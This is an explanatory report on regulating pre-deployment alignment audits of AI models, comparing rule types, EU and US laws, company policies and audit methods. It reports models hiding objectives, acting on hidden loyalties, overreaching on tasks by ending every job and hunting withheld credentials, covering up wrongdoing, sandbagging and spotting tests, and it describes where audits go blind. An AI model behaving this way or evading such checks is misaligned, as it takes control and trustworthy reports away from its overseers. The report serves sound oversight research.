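# Should rules for pre-deployment alignment audits name the methods or set the result?

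## What is an alignment audit, and what can a rule about it require?

An alignment audit is a systematic investigation into whether an AI model has undesired goals or behaviors, including ones it hides. Alignment here means how closely what a model pursues matches what its developer intended. The two can differ because training rewards outputs that look good, and a model that produces them for an unwanted reason gets the same reward as one that produces them for the right reason.

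*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) said that the open question about the most capable models was how governments would regulate them, not whether they would. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of such models to evaluate them. A rule that requires an alignment audit before release could name the methods, set a result the developer must reach, or make the developer plan and justify its own search. Methods named in a rule may be the wrong ones within a year, but an inspector may have nothing to check if the rule leaves them open.

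Most safety testing looks for cases in which a model visibly behaves badly. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an audit as a search for the motives behind a model's behavior. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed would score well with a reward model (a second AI system that grades answers during training) and to deny that it was doing so. The visible symptom was that the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. A tester marking the recipes would have recorded this as a quirk, but the auditors had to find out why the model did it.

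An alignment audit is narrower than an "AI audit." *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of whole companies, which would cover unintended model behavior, misuse, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. An alignment audit falls under unintended model behavior, and either the developer or an outside team can carry it out.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

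A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do some harmful thing, such as break into a computer network, when someone pushes it to try, while an alignment audit examines what the model does when it has the choice. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, use the usual terms for this distinction: a capability is what a system can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do. They consider "propensity" more flexible and less loaded than "alignment".

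Capability results and propensity results are poor guides to each other. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models would do if given dangerous tools, found that general capability was largely unrelated to safety propensity, so more capable models were not inherently safer under pressure.

Questions about capability and tendency also need different kinds of evidence. A single success, such as breaking into a network, shows that a model has a capability, but establishing a tendency takes more than one run because the question is how often the model does something and in what circumstances. Good behavior in a test is also weak evidence if the model recognizes that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness whether or not the model says so. The two kinds of question overlap somewhat, because a model that deliberately underperforms makes a capability test unreliable,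 and whether it would do so is an alignment question.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) models the difference between abilities and propensities mathematically. In item response theory, the standard mathematics of ability testing, the probability of success rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases relative to the task's difficulty, so more ability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity, each task has a lower and an upper bound, and the system does well only if its level lies between them. An AI that gives financial advice, for example, can fail by being too bold or too timid. A regulator can therefore set a minimum score for an ability, but for many propensities it would need a range that varies by task. The limit for concealed sabotage is simpler to set because no amount is acceptable.

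Auditors use four kinds of methods. In behavioral red-teaming, they put a model through adversarial or unusual conversations and tasks and judge what it does. In an interpretability sweep, they search the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, for signs of deception, hidden goals or awareness of being tested. A honeypot is a staged situation where the model seems able to misbehave unobserved. Auditors also compare the model with model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw, to learn what such a flaw looks like and whether a given method would catch it. Red-teaming and honeypots can work with black-box access, which covers only the model's inputs and outputs, but a sweep needs white-box access, which also covers the internals. An audit's search effort consists of the skilled hours, computing and access that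 go into it, and the number of independent teams and methods.

### Three kinds of rule

Legal scholars sort safety rules by the stage of a firm's work they target. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide that work into planning, acting and output. A prescriptive rule targets the acting stage by naming the technology a firm must use or the steps it must follow. An outcome standard, also called a performance standard, targets output by setting a result and leaving the methods open. A management-based rule targets planning by requiring the firm to write its own plan for finding and reducing a risk. Most versions also require the firm to follow that plan and justify it.

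Meat inspection in the United States shows why a regulator might want a management-based rule. Federal inspectors traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, a method nicknamed "poke and sniff" that detects microbes poorly. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued rules requiring each meat and poultry plant to list the hazards in its own process, find the points where it could control them, set a limit for each point, monitor that point, and correct the process when a reading exceeded the limit. The department also tests for E. coli and Salmonella, but it can sample only a little of the meat, and some meat has to ship before the results are back.

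In Coglianese and Lazer's account, the best kind of rule depends on how easily government can measure output and how much firms differ and change. If government can measure the output, or a good proxy for it, at low cost, an outcome standard is workable and usually cheaper than prescription, because firms can look for the least expensive method. If firms run similar operations and their technology is stable, a regulator can work out one good method and prescribe it. If output is hard to measure and firms differ or keep changing, both approaches work badly and the case for a management-based rule is strongest.

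Alignment auditing seems to be a hard case both for rules that set a result and for rules that name methods. Nobody can reliably measure hidden goals, and even how to grade a model's tendencies is unsettled. Romero and colleagues had one language model write test items, each aimed at a stated range of some propensity, and had another model judge the range without seeing the intended answer. The intended and judged ranges matched exactly on 30.5 percent of 8,374 items and were within one level at both ends on 83.2 percent. The case for prescribing methods depends on firms being similar and their technology being stable. The leading developers are few and build broadly similar systems, but their technology changes from month to month.

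This is a presumption, other things being equal, and Coglianese and Lazer stress that the benefits are only potential. A firm knows more about its own risks than the regulator does, and may prefer to keep that knowledge to itself, or to avoid learning about the risks at all. In their example, a planning exercise has a 10 percent chance of uncovering a change worth $1 million to the firm. Its expected value is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the exercise uncovers a change that benefits only the public and that the regulator will force the firm to make, at a cost of $2 million, the expected value falls to minus $100,000 and the firm does not plan.

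The most important thing an alignment audit can find is a reason to delay the release or retrain the model, so a rule that only obliges developers to act on what they discover would give them an incentive to look less hard. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that a duty to act needs to come with at least some duty to plan, and that the planning must be open enough for the regulator to judge the data for itself.

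### Degrees of specificity

*Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) reports that officials and researchers at a Harvard workshop treated rigid prescriptions and flexible goals as end points of a spectrum, whereas public argument tends to present them as a choice between two options. A regulator can require that vegetation beside a railroad track "does not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility", or that it stay at least three feet from the track. Both are outcome standards, but the three-foot version leaves the railroad very little to decide. A goal can also come close to prescribing a method. In *Wood v. General Motors* (1988), a case cited by the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, the court observed that requiring that a driver be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring that the vehicle have lights.

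Management-based rules vary just as much. Massachusetts asked firms to make a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways to use fewer toxic chemicals. The federal rule on chemical accidents lists eight topics that a plant's operating procedures must address, from initial startup to equipment inspections.

So a legislator must choose which stage to act on and how specific to make the wording, and can make both choices separately for each requirement. Schuett and colleagues recommend this for AI. The same law can contain a principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" and a detailed testing protocol, and the wording can become more specific as good practice emerges. One intermediate option is an equivalence clause, which names a method but lets a firm use another that it shows to be at least as good.

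Someone who calls for "performance-based" audit rules may want a measured result or only a documented process. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* notes that some professionals use the term for rules that require a management program and a risk analysis. Such rules are prescriptive in one sense, because they tell firms how to manage themselves and allow no alternative.

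### A standard on the model or a standard on the audit

An outcome standard for alignment could apply to the model, setting how safe it must be, or to the audit, setting how good the search for misalignment must be. It is easy to confuse the two when discussing "outcome-based" rules, but they raise quite different difficulties.

The quality of an audit is separate from the safety of the model it examines, and Brundage and colleagues base their proposal on this distinction. Their four AI Assurance Levels grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions warrant, not how safe the product is. Higher levels require deeper access and less reliance on the company's word. The proposal describes the two highest levels as not yet technically or organizationally feasible.

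Audit quality at least has a natural measure. Researchers can plant flaws in models and calculate the detection rate, which is the share found by auditors who do not know what was planted. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models for this purpose in *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, that the model does not reveal when asked. A new model awaiting release has no comparable list of known flaws. The developer has to predict how it will behave over millions of future conversations, and Coglianese and colleagues report that outcome standards become much harder to apply when regulators must rely on prediction instead of measurement.

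A hypothetical example shows how the two standards connect. Suppose one new model in ten has a hidden goal, and an audit detects 80 percent of such goals and never raises a false alarm. Of 100 models, ten have a hidden goal, the audit catches eight, and 92 pass. Two of those 92, or about 2.2 percent, still have a hidden goal. If the audit detected only 50 percent, five of the 95 models that passed would have one, or about 5.3 percent. A better audit therefore makes the set of released models safer. But calculating how likely it is that a model that passed has a hidden goal also requires knowing what share of new models have one, and nobody knows the real figure. It also requires assuming that auditors find real flaws as readily as planted ones.

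In *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), Apollo Research, which audits AI systems, argues that even imperfect searches are useful because catching some flaws lowers the risk. It also lists false confidence among the dangers of auditing. If a standard covers only the audit, a developer could search very well, find a hidden goal, and release the model anyway, unless another rule specifies what must follow from a finding.

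### One duty, four wordings

Take the duty "look for hidden goals before release". A legislator could write it in any of these ways, with placeholder numbers.

| Kind of rule | Wording |
|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | Before release, the developer shall run 5,000 adversarial conversations from the scheduled list, 200 honeypot tasks, and one interpretability sweep for deception and hidden goals. |
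| Outcome standard on the model | The developer shall not release a model that acts on a concealed goal in more than one of every 100,000 tasks. |
| Outcome standard on the audit | The developer shall use an audit procedure that finds at least 80 percent of the flaws in a set of test models held by the regulator, and raises false alarms on no more than 5 percent of sound ones. |
| Management-based rule | The developer shall identify how the model could have acquired hidden goals, choose and justify methods for finding them, carry out the plan, and record what it found and what it left unsearched. |

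Under the prescriptive rule, the inspector checks records to see whether the 5,000 conversations took place, whether they came from the list, and whether someone ran the sweep on the version that went on sale. The National Academies consider this ease of checking the main attraction of prescriptive rules. But the inspector could not tell from the logs whether the procedure was capable of finding anything.

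The standard on the model is the hardest for an inspector to check. To verify a rate of one in 100,000 directly, she would need several hundred thousand realistic tasks, a reliable way to recognize when the model is acting on a concealed goal, and a model that behaves the same under test as in use. Otherwise she has to penalize the developer after an incident, which is a poor arrangement where the harm could be catastrophic. The regulator could instead set an official test and treat a pass as compliance. But the test would then be the rule in effect, and a mandatory test protocol is close to a prescriptive rule. Coglianese and colleagues describe this return to prescription in nuclear safety, where a broad performance goal can come with strict instructions on how to model the plant.

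Under a rule that sets a standard for the audit, the inspector hands over the test models, keeps the answer key, and counts hits and false alarms. She then has to confirm that the developer used the same procedure, with at least as much search effort, on the model it means to sell. A rule without this check would let a developer use a strong team on the test models and two junior staff on the real audit. The test models also have to stay secret and be replaced regularly, or developers will tune their procedure to them.

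Under the management-based rule, the inspector checks that the plan covers the required elements, that the developer followed it, and that the reasons for any omissions hold up. The developer may present all this as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Judging a safety case takes expertise close to the developer's own. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 report by the General Accounting Office, the auditing arm of Congress, which found that the government had inspectors in every meat plant but that they typically lacked the technical knowledge to evaluate the plans.

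## What do present laws and company policies require?

Most of the rules that now bind developers of advanced AI are management-based. The European Union and California both require a developer to plan how it will deal with severe risks, follow the plan, and disclose some of what it finds. Neither gives a full list of methods for finding misalignment or sets a maximum rate of misbehavior for a model. They differ mainly in what an official can do about a weak plan. A European official can object that the developer's tests fall short of the state of the art, while a Californian official can do little more than check whether the developer did what it said it would.

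### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties for model developers apply to makers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55(1)(a) requires these developers to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". Point (b) requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks and their sources.

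Adversarial testing is the only evaluation method that Article 55 names. A developer that did none would be in breach, but the article doesn't specify how much to do, what to look for, or whether anyone should examine the model's internals. It also requires protocols to be standardised and to reflect the state of the art. These requirements are in tension, because a protocol becomes standardised when people agree on it and stop changing it, while the state of the art keeps moving. Alignment auditing has no agreed protocol yet, so for now compliance depends mostly on whether an audit reflects the state of the art.

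Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to assess systemic risks and their sources but doesn't mention misalignment. Recital 110, in the preamble, lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that deserve attention. Recitals guide how courts read a law but impose no duties of their own. The duty to look for hidden goals therefore depends on interpreting Article 55 to include loss of control as a systemic risk and misalignment as one of its sources.

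Under Article 55(2), developers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply, until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. Those that follow neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the European Commission. This resembles an equivalence clause, except that the developer replaces a whole code rather than one named method.

### The European Code of Practice

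Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

The safety chapter deals with misalignment directly. Every signatory must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". An appendix lists features of a model that could give rise to such risks. Some are capabilities and others are propensities, including misalignment with human intent and harmful resistance to having its goals changed. A developer that tested only its model's capabilities would therefore miss part of what the Code requires.

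A signatory to the Code works out how each risk could come about, evaluates the model, and compares the results with its own criteria for acceptable risk. It can go ahead only if the risk meets those criteria, and it must give its reasons in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Code is thus a management-based rule that includes an outcome standard for the model, but the developer decides how strict that standard is.

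The evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art". The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. This standard is demanding, because a developer can't defend a poor audit by showing that its competitors' audits are just as poor. It is also vague, because the Code doesn't specify which methods are at the forefront for misalignment, or how well a new method has to work before developers must adopt it. The developer makes these judgments first, and the AI Office can dispute them.

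The Code gives examples of evaluation methods: question-and-answer sets, task-based tests, benchmarks, red-teaming, studies of how much a model helps people do harm, model organisms, simulations, and stand-ins for tests that use classified material. Because these are only examples, a developer could leave out model organisms without breaching the Code for that reason alone. Honeypots would fit under simulations. The list does not include interpretability, although the Code elsewhere counts a model's activations among the things evaluators may need to see.

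Two requirements outside the list may matter more for an alignment audit, and a benchmark with a fixed answer key meets neither. Signatories must include open-ended testing, which looks for behavior nobody predicted. They must also use techniques that reduce the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators, for instance by underperforming on purpose.

The Code requires that evaluators have enough time to design, debug, run and analyze their tests, and gives at least 20 business days as an example that suits most risks and methods. This is the closest the Code comes to setting a number for search effort, which also depends on staff and computing. Two people can search much less in four weeks than twelve can, but the Code requires only that staff and computing be adequate. Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or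 the developer searched for evaluators and found none.

One of the Code's recitals supports developers who achieve equal or better safety by other means, and describes this as advancing the state of the art. So in principle, a developer with a better way to find hidden goals could use it before the Code is amended.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access that can include source code. This may be the most important power for alignment, because a developer can write a good report about a search that could not have found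 anything.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe their approach to a list of topics, including their thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, their use of outside assessors, and their reviews before deployment. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

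This law is a management-based rule with a strong element of disclosure, and it names no evaluation method. It lists what a developer must describe, such as its approach to using third parties, but doesn't fix how much those third parties should do.

SB 53 addresses misalignment in its definition of catastrophic risk, which covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition lists "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as one way a model can contribute to such an incident. The framework must also address risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including risks from a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". This requirement extends the law beyond pre-deployment audits to models that may never go on sale.

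The third place is the list of critical safety incidents that developers must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The list includes cases where a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. But the law excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, so a developer doesn't have to file an incident report when a honeypot test catches a model deceiving it, even though the same behavior during ordinary work could require one.

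The exclusion makes sense. Coglianese and Lazer argued that firms look less hard when a finding will hurt them, so a developer that had to file a report after every successful honeypot would have a reason to build fewer of them. But the exclusion also means the state may not learn about the most informative results of an alignment audit unless they appear in the published summary.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for a developer's failure to follow its own framework. Suppose a developer red-teams a new model thoroughly but never searches its activations, although two competitors have published useful results from doing so. In Europe, the AI Office could argue that the evaluation was not state of the art, though it might lose. In California, the attorney general would first have to find a sentence in the framework where the developer promised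 such a search. Developers that promise less therefore face less risk of penalties in California, provided that their frameworks cover the required topics.

New York nearly adopted an outcome standard for models. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", but it set no numerical threshold for that risk. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has since passed a similar law, and all three focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

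### The case for leaving the methods open

In *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), John Bailey defends the three state laws. He argues that lawmakers should begin by requiring transparency, because rules that prescribe methods can't keep up with AI development. A law that named today's methods would need amending whenever researchers found better ones, while a duty to publish and follow a framework applies to whatever methods the framework contains.

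The longest defense of the California law, SB 53, is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by a team of thirteen writers led by Scott Singer at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. It starts from an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, and one that waits may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence that later rules can draw on. Because companies hold most of the expertise, the law leaves them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives public bodies some power to check the disclosures.

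This argument is persuasive against writing a detailed protocol into a statute this year, but weaker as a defense of leaving the key terms undefined, which is the usual complaint about laws of this type. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk down to the number of casualties, but it does not define an adequate assessment or set minimum content for one. A developer that promises "rigorous testing for deceptive behavior" in its framework could satisfy the law with two employees talking to the model for a week, or with three months of work by several teams with access to the model's internals.

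This vagueness also undermines the law's purpose. Disclosures are useful as evidence only if someone can compare them. If one developer reports that its model misbehaved in 3 of 200 honeypots, and another reports that it found no cause for concern, a legislator who reads both learns little about which model is safer or which method works. Ziosi and her co-writers recognize part of the problem. They list how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make, and conclude that the state will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

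The flexible design therefore depends heavily on the "verify" half, which is less developed. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the Carnegie report's writers, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of its advisers, has joined OpenAI. Another writer now works for the California office that receives the incident reports. These moves don't make the argument wrong. But people who understand these systems tend to move between such employers, and a government that wants to check companies' claims will be hiring from the same small group.

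### Voluntary tests and pledges in the United States

The US federal government has no binding rule on alignment audits. It has a voluntary testing framework, which an executive order of 2 June 2026 called for and the White House completed by August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests are cybersecurity assessments, run before a model's wider release, that gauge what it could do as an attacker.

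These tests measure dangerous capabilities, not how likely a model is to attack something unprompted. The timing is a little odd because the framework came out weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers alignment. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that a company should have: internal controls, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator who checks this independently, and a board committee that oversees all of it. The controls have to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of models, according to the text quoted in Duball's *White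 House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They should also keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.

The accord is management-based in form, and its outside auditor assesses whether the company's controls are working, a narrower job than an alignment audit, which investigates the model itself. The accord's auditor could confirm that a company has a monitoring system, that staff respond to its alerts, and that the board gets its reports, without ever testing whether the model has a hidden goal. The accord also doesn't make release conditional on the auditor's findings. It does, however, apply during training as well as deployment, so it takes effect earlier than most pre-release rules.

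According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the signatories have since agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by the same date. The signatories set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

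Each of the six companies sets its own minimum standards for alignment monitoring. The commitment is to internal standards, so outsiders may not learn what they contain. If the companies wrote similar standards and published them, these could become the industry's first common minimum for alignment monitoring.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Duball found no announced mechanism for enforcing it. But according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented the accord as a start.

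### Britain's advisory approach

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested advanced models before release for about three years, longer than almost any other public body. It has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-deployment tests, but warn that its access depends on companies' goodwill and has come under threat.

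The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) sets out the technical practices that the institute considers most urgent. It argues that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices for managing risk, and that some risks now emerge while a model is still in development. The institute says it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wants to help the industry arrive at best practice, which could later inform formal technical standards.

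A statement like this can still gain legal force elsewhere. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and Europe's Code measures them against the state of the art. Once several leading developers adopt a practice that the institute recommends, a developer that ignores it has to explain why to the AI Office. At present, much of the content of flexible rules comes from advisory bodies and the companies themselves.

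### What the companies have written for themselves

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit the new laws. The framework covers both what California law calls catastrophic risks and what EU law calls systemic risks. It applies to models OpenAI has released and "in some cases" to models it uses internally, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond what the law requires.

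OpenAI went considerably further in September. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which can serve as a form of outcome standard. OpenAI calls this goal an "aspirational north star" and accepts that arguments about AI models are not yet as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

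The guidelines name many steps, which *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news report by 卜, describes in detail. To lower the chance that training produces misalignment, staff and automated agents review the training data and repair tasks in which a model could earn reward by cheating. They also track whether the model recognizes that it is being tested and changes its behavior. Few documents of this kind address evaluation awareness so explicitly. The company keeps tamper-proof records of what its agents do during training, evaluation and internal use, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the training run stops automatically.

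After the training team writes its safety case, another employee looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and the research, safety and science heads who take part can each veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument, and any discovery that could invalidate the argument, such as a security flaw, triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

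In principle, the dissenting report addresses a weakness of management-based rules. The people who write a plan usually want it to pass, and an outside inspector may lack the expertise to find its flaws. A colleague who knows the system and is assigned to attack the plan is better placed to find them. But that colleague still works for the company, as does everyone with a veto. The guidelines also leave some important quantities unspecified. Monitoring must have high recall, meaning it catches most misbehavior, but this requirement applies only to known types of misbehavior and has no stated minimum. OpenAI is still putting the guidelines into practice and expects to revise them.

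Anthropic relies more on argument after the fact. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026, commits the company to publishing risk reports every three to six months. The reports explain what its models can do, how the models might cause serious harm and what protections are in place, and they estimate the overall risk. In some circumstances, outside reviewers examine a report with few or no redactions.

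This kind of report is unusually direct about misalignment. In an October 2025 pilot, Anthropic assessed how likely its model Claude Opus 4 was to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging work on its own initiative, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It cited evidence that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it would have struggled to act on such goals unnoticed. METR, an independent evaluation organization, reviewed the argument. Readers can at least see which claims support the conclusion and challenge the weakest. However, the policy doesn't bind Anthropic to a fixed set of audit methods, and the company can change the policy, as it has several times.

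The table sorts these texts by kind. "Names a method" refers to methods of finding misalignment.

| Text | Force | Kind of rule | Misalignment | Names a method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding; enforceable since August 2026 | Management-based, with one prescribed method | Only in a recital | Adversarial testing |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary route to compliance | Management-based; developer sets acceptable risk | Explicit, under loss of control | Open-ended testing; others, including model organisms, as examples |
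| California SB 53 | Binding | Management-based, with disclosure | Evading control; circumventing oversight; deceiving the developer | No |
| New York and Illinois laws | Enacted; New York's applies from January 2027 | Close to California's | Close to California's | No |
| US testing framework | Voluntary | Capability test | Outside its scope | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Management-based, with an outside check on controls | "Alignment" named, not defined | No |
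| UK AI Security Institute statement | Advisory | Recommended practice | Risks during development | Sets no requirement |
| OpenAI training guidelines | Company policy | Management-based, with prescribed steps | Central | Yes, including tracking of test awareness |
| Anthropic scaling policy | Company policy | Management-based, with published risk reports | Central to its sabotage reports | No fixed set |

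## How does each method work, and what does it miss?

Article 55 of the EU AI Act names only one evaluation method, "adversarial testing", which could mean asking a model awkward questions for an afternoon or running thousands of staged sessions on real computers. The names of the other auditing methods are just as broad. Anthropic describes its audits at length in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and these show how many choices remain after a developer picks a method.

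### Behavioral red-teaming

Behavioral red-teaming is slow by hand, so developers now use other models for much of the work. In an automated audit, an investigator model stages a scenario, the target model responds, and a judge model reads the transcript and scores the target's behavior.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that only selected partners could use, describes an audit of about 2,300 sessions. Two investigator models each ran one session on each of about 1,150 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. In one scenario, the investigator cast the target as "Aria", an assistant whose maker earns money by placing sponsored products in its cooking advice without telling the user. The judge scored each session on several dozen dimensions, including deception of users, reckless use of tools, and warmth.

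The investigator can write the target's system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation), play the user, invent tools and their results, and insert turns that the target never wrote. It can also rewind and try again, so one session may contain dozens of separate conversations. In some sessions, the target has real tools on an isolated computer, occasionally with copies of Anthropic's own code.

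Most of this needs only black-box access, but an ordinary customer can't do all of it. For example, Anthropic no longer offers customers the strongest form of prefilling, in which the tester writes the start of a reply and the model has to finish it.

A finding is a transcript that the judge scores badly. Ideally, a person then reads it and agrees with the judge. Average scores are harder to use. The judge scores nearly every transcript on every dimension, even checking a conversation about personal finance for political propaganda, so the average depends on the mix of scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the scores as useful mainly for comparing models. If a rule set a maximum average score, a developer could meet it by adding dull scenarios.

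The judge may also favor models related to it. Anthropic saw no sign of this in the Mythos Preview audit, where Mythos Preview was one of its own judges. But a later model, Mythos 5.1, graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

Outsiders can run a similar audit with Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. The user supplies "seed instructions", each describing a scenario to explore. An auditor model acts out each seed with the target, using Anthropic's set of permitted moves, such as sending a message, faking a tool's result or rolling the conversation back. A judge model scores the transcripts. At launch, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 leading models and drew out deception, attempts to subvert oversight, and cooperation with misuse. The current version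 comes with over 170 seeds, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, took over Petri's development in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic handed Petri over so that people would see its results as neutral. To compare Mythos Preview with other companies' models in Petri, Anthropic used auditor models from two developers and averaged the scores of judge models from three, which reduces the risk of family bias.

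Anthropic's internal audit now differs from the public tool, and the company keeps most of its scenarios secret. Published scenarios could end up in the training data of later models, which might then recognize the test. A regulator that listed its scenarios in published rules would have the same problem.

The main weakness of red-teaming is that it finds only the behavior its scenarios provoke. Anthropic learned this from early versions of Mythos Preview, which its staff were already using. When a researcher asked one version to end a single evaluation job, it ended every similar job anyone was running. Other versions searched the memory of running programs for passwords and access keys that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. Anthropic had run its automated audit regularly during training, but the audit didn't clearly show how severe such behavior could be, because an investigator struggles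 to imitate long sessions on a networked computer.

Anthropic had also kept the first usable version out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen kinds of check. Those checks also missed the most worrying behavior, which Anthropic found only by monitoring real internal use. The company thinks these models were taking reckless shortcuts on their assigned tasks and had no hidden goal. Still, an auditor who had seen only the staged sessions would have underestimated the danger.

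By September 2026 the audit had grown to about 4,100 sessions, but Anthropic still listed seven blind spots. Most sessions are in English, and few are very long. When a scenario involves several AI agents, the investigator plays every agent except the one being audited, which may not resemble how real agents interact. The audit also has too few impossible tasks, which matter because models sometimes look for holes in their sandbox (the sealed environment they run in) when they can't finish a task any other way.

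More scenarios would help with those gaps, but not much with very rare behavior. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cases of early Mythos Preview versions covering up wrongdoing in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. If the 2,300 audit sessions had been no more tempting than ordinary use, the chance that any of them contained such a case would have been about 0.2 percent. The sessions were designed to tempt the model, which raises that chance by an unknown amount. Anthropic regards the difficulty of catching very rare behavior as an inherent limit of behavioral testing.

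An audit's strength also depends on the investigator, so the same list of scenarios can produce a weak audit or a strong one. Mythos Preview was a far better investigator than earlier models and drew out worrying behavior in more realistic scenarios. A rule that required "automated behavioral red-teaming" would not specify the scenarios, the investigator, the judge, the length of the sessions, the number of repeats, or the score that counts as a finding. A developer could comply by running Petri's built-in seeds once with the cheapest investigator model available.

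### Interpretability sweeps

An interpretability sweep needs white-box access. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, and each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A single number rarely means anything, because the model represents each concept with many numbers that it also uses for other concepts, so researchers need tools to make the lists readable.

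A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that learns to rebuild each list by combining patterns from a large dictionary. It is called "sparse" because only a few patterns are active at a time. Researchers call the patterns features, and label each one by looking at the text that activates it most strongly. One feature might respond to passages about concealment, and another to security risks. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

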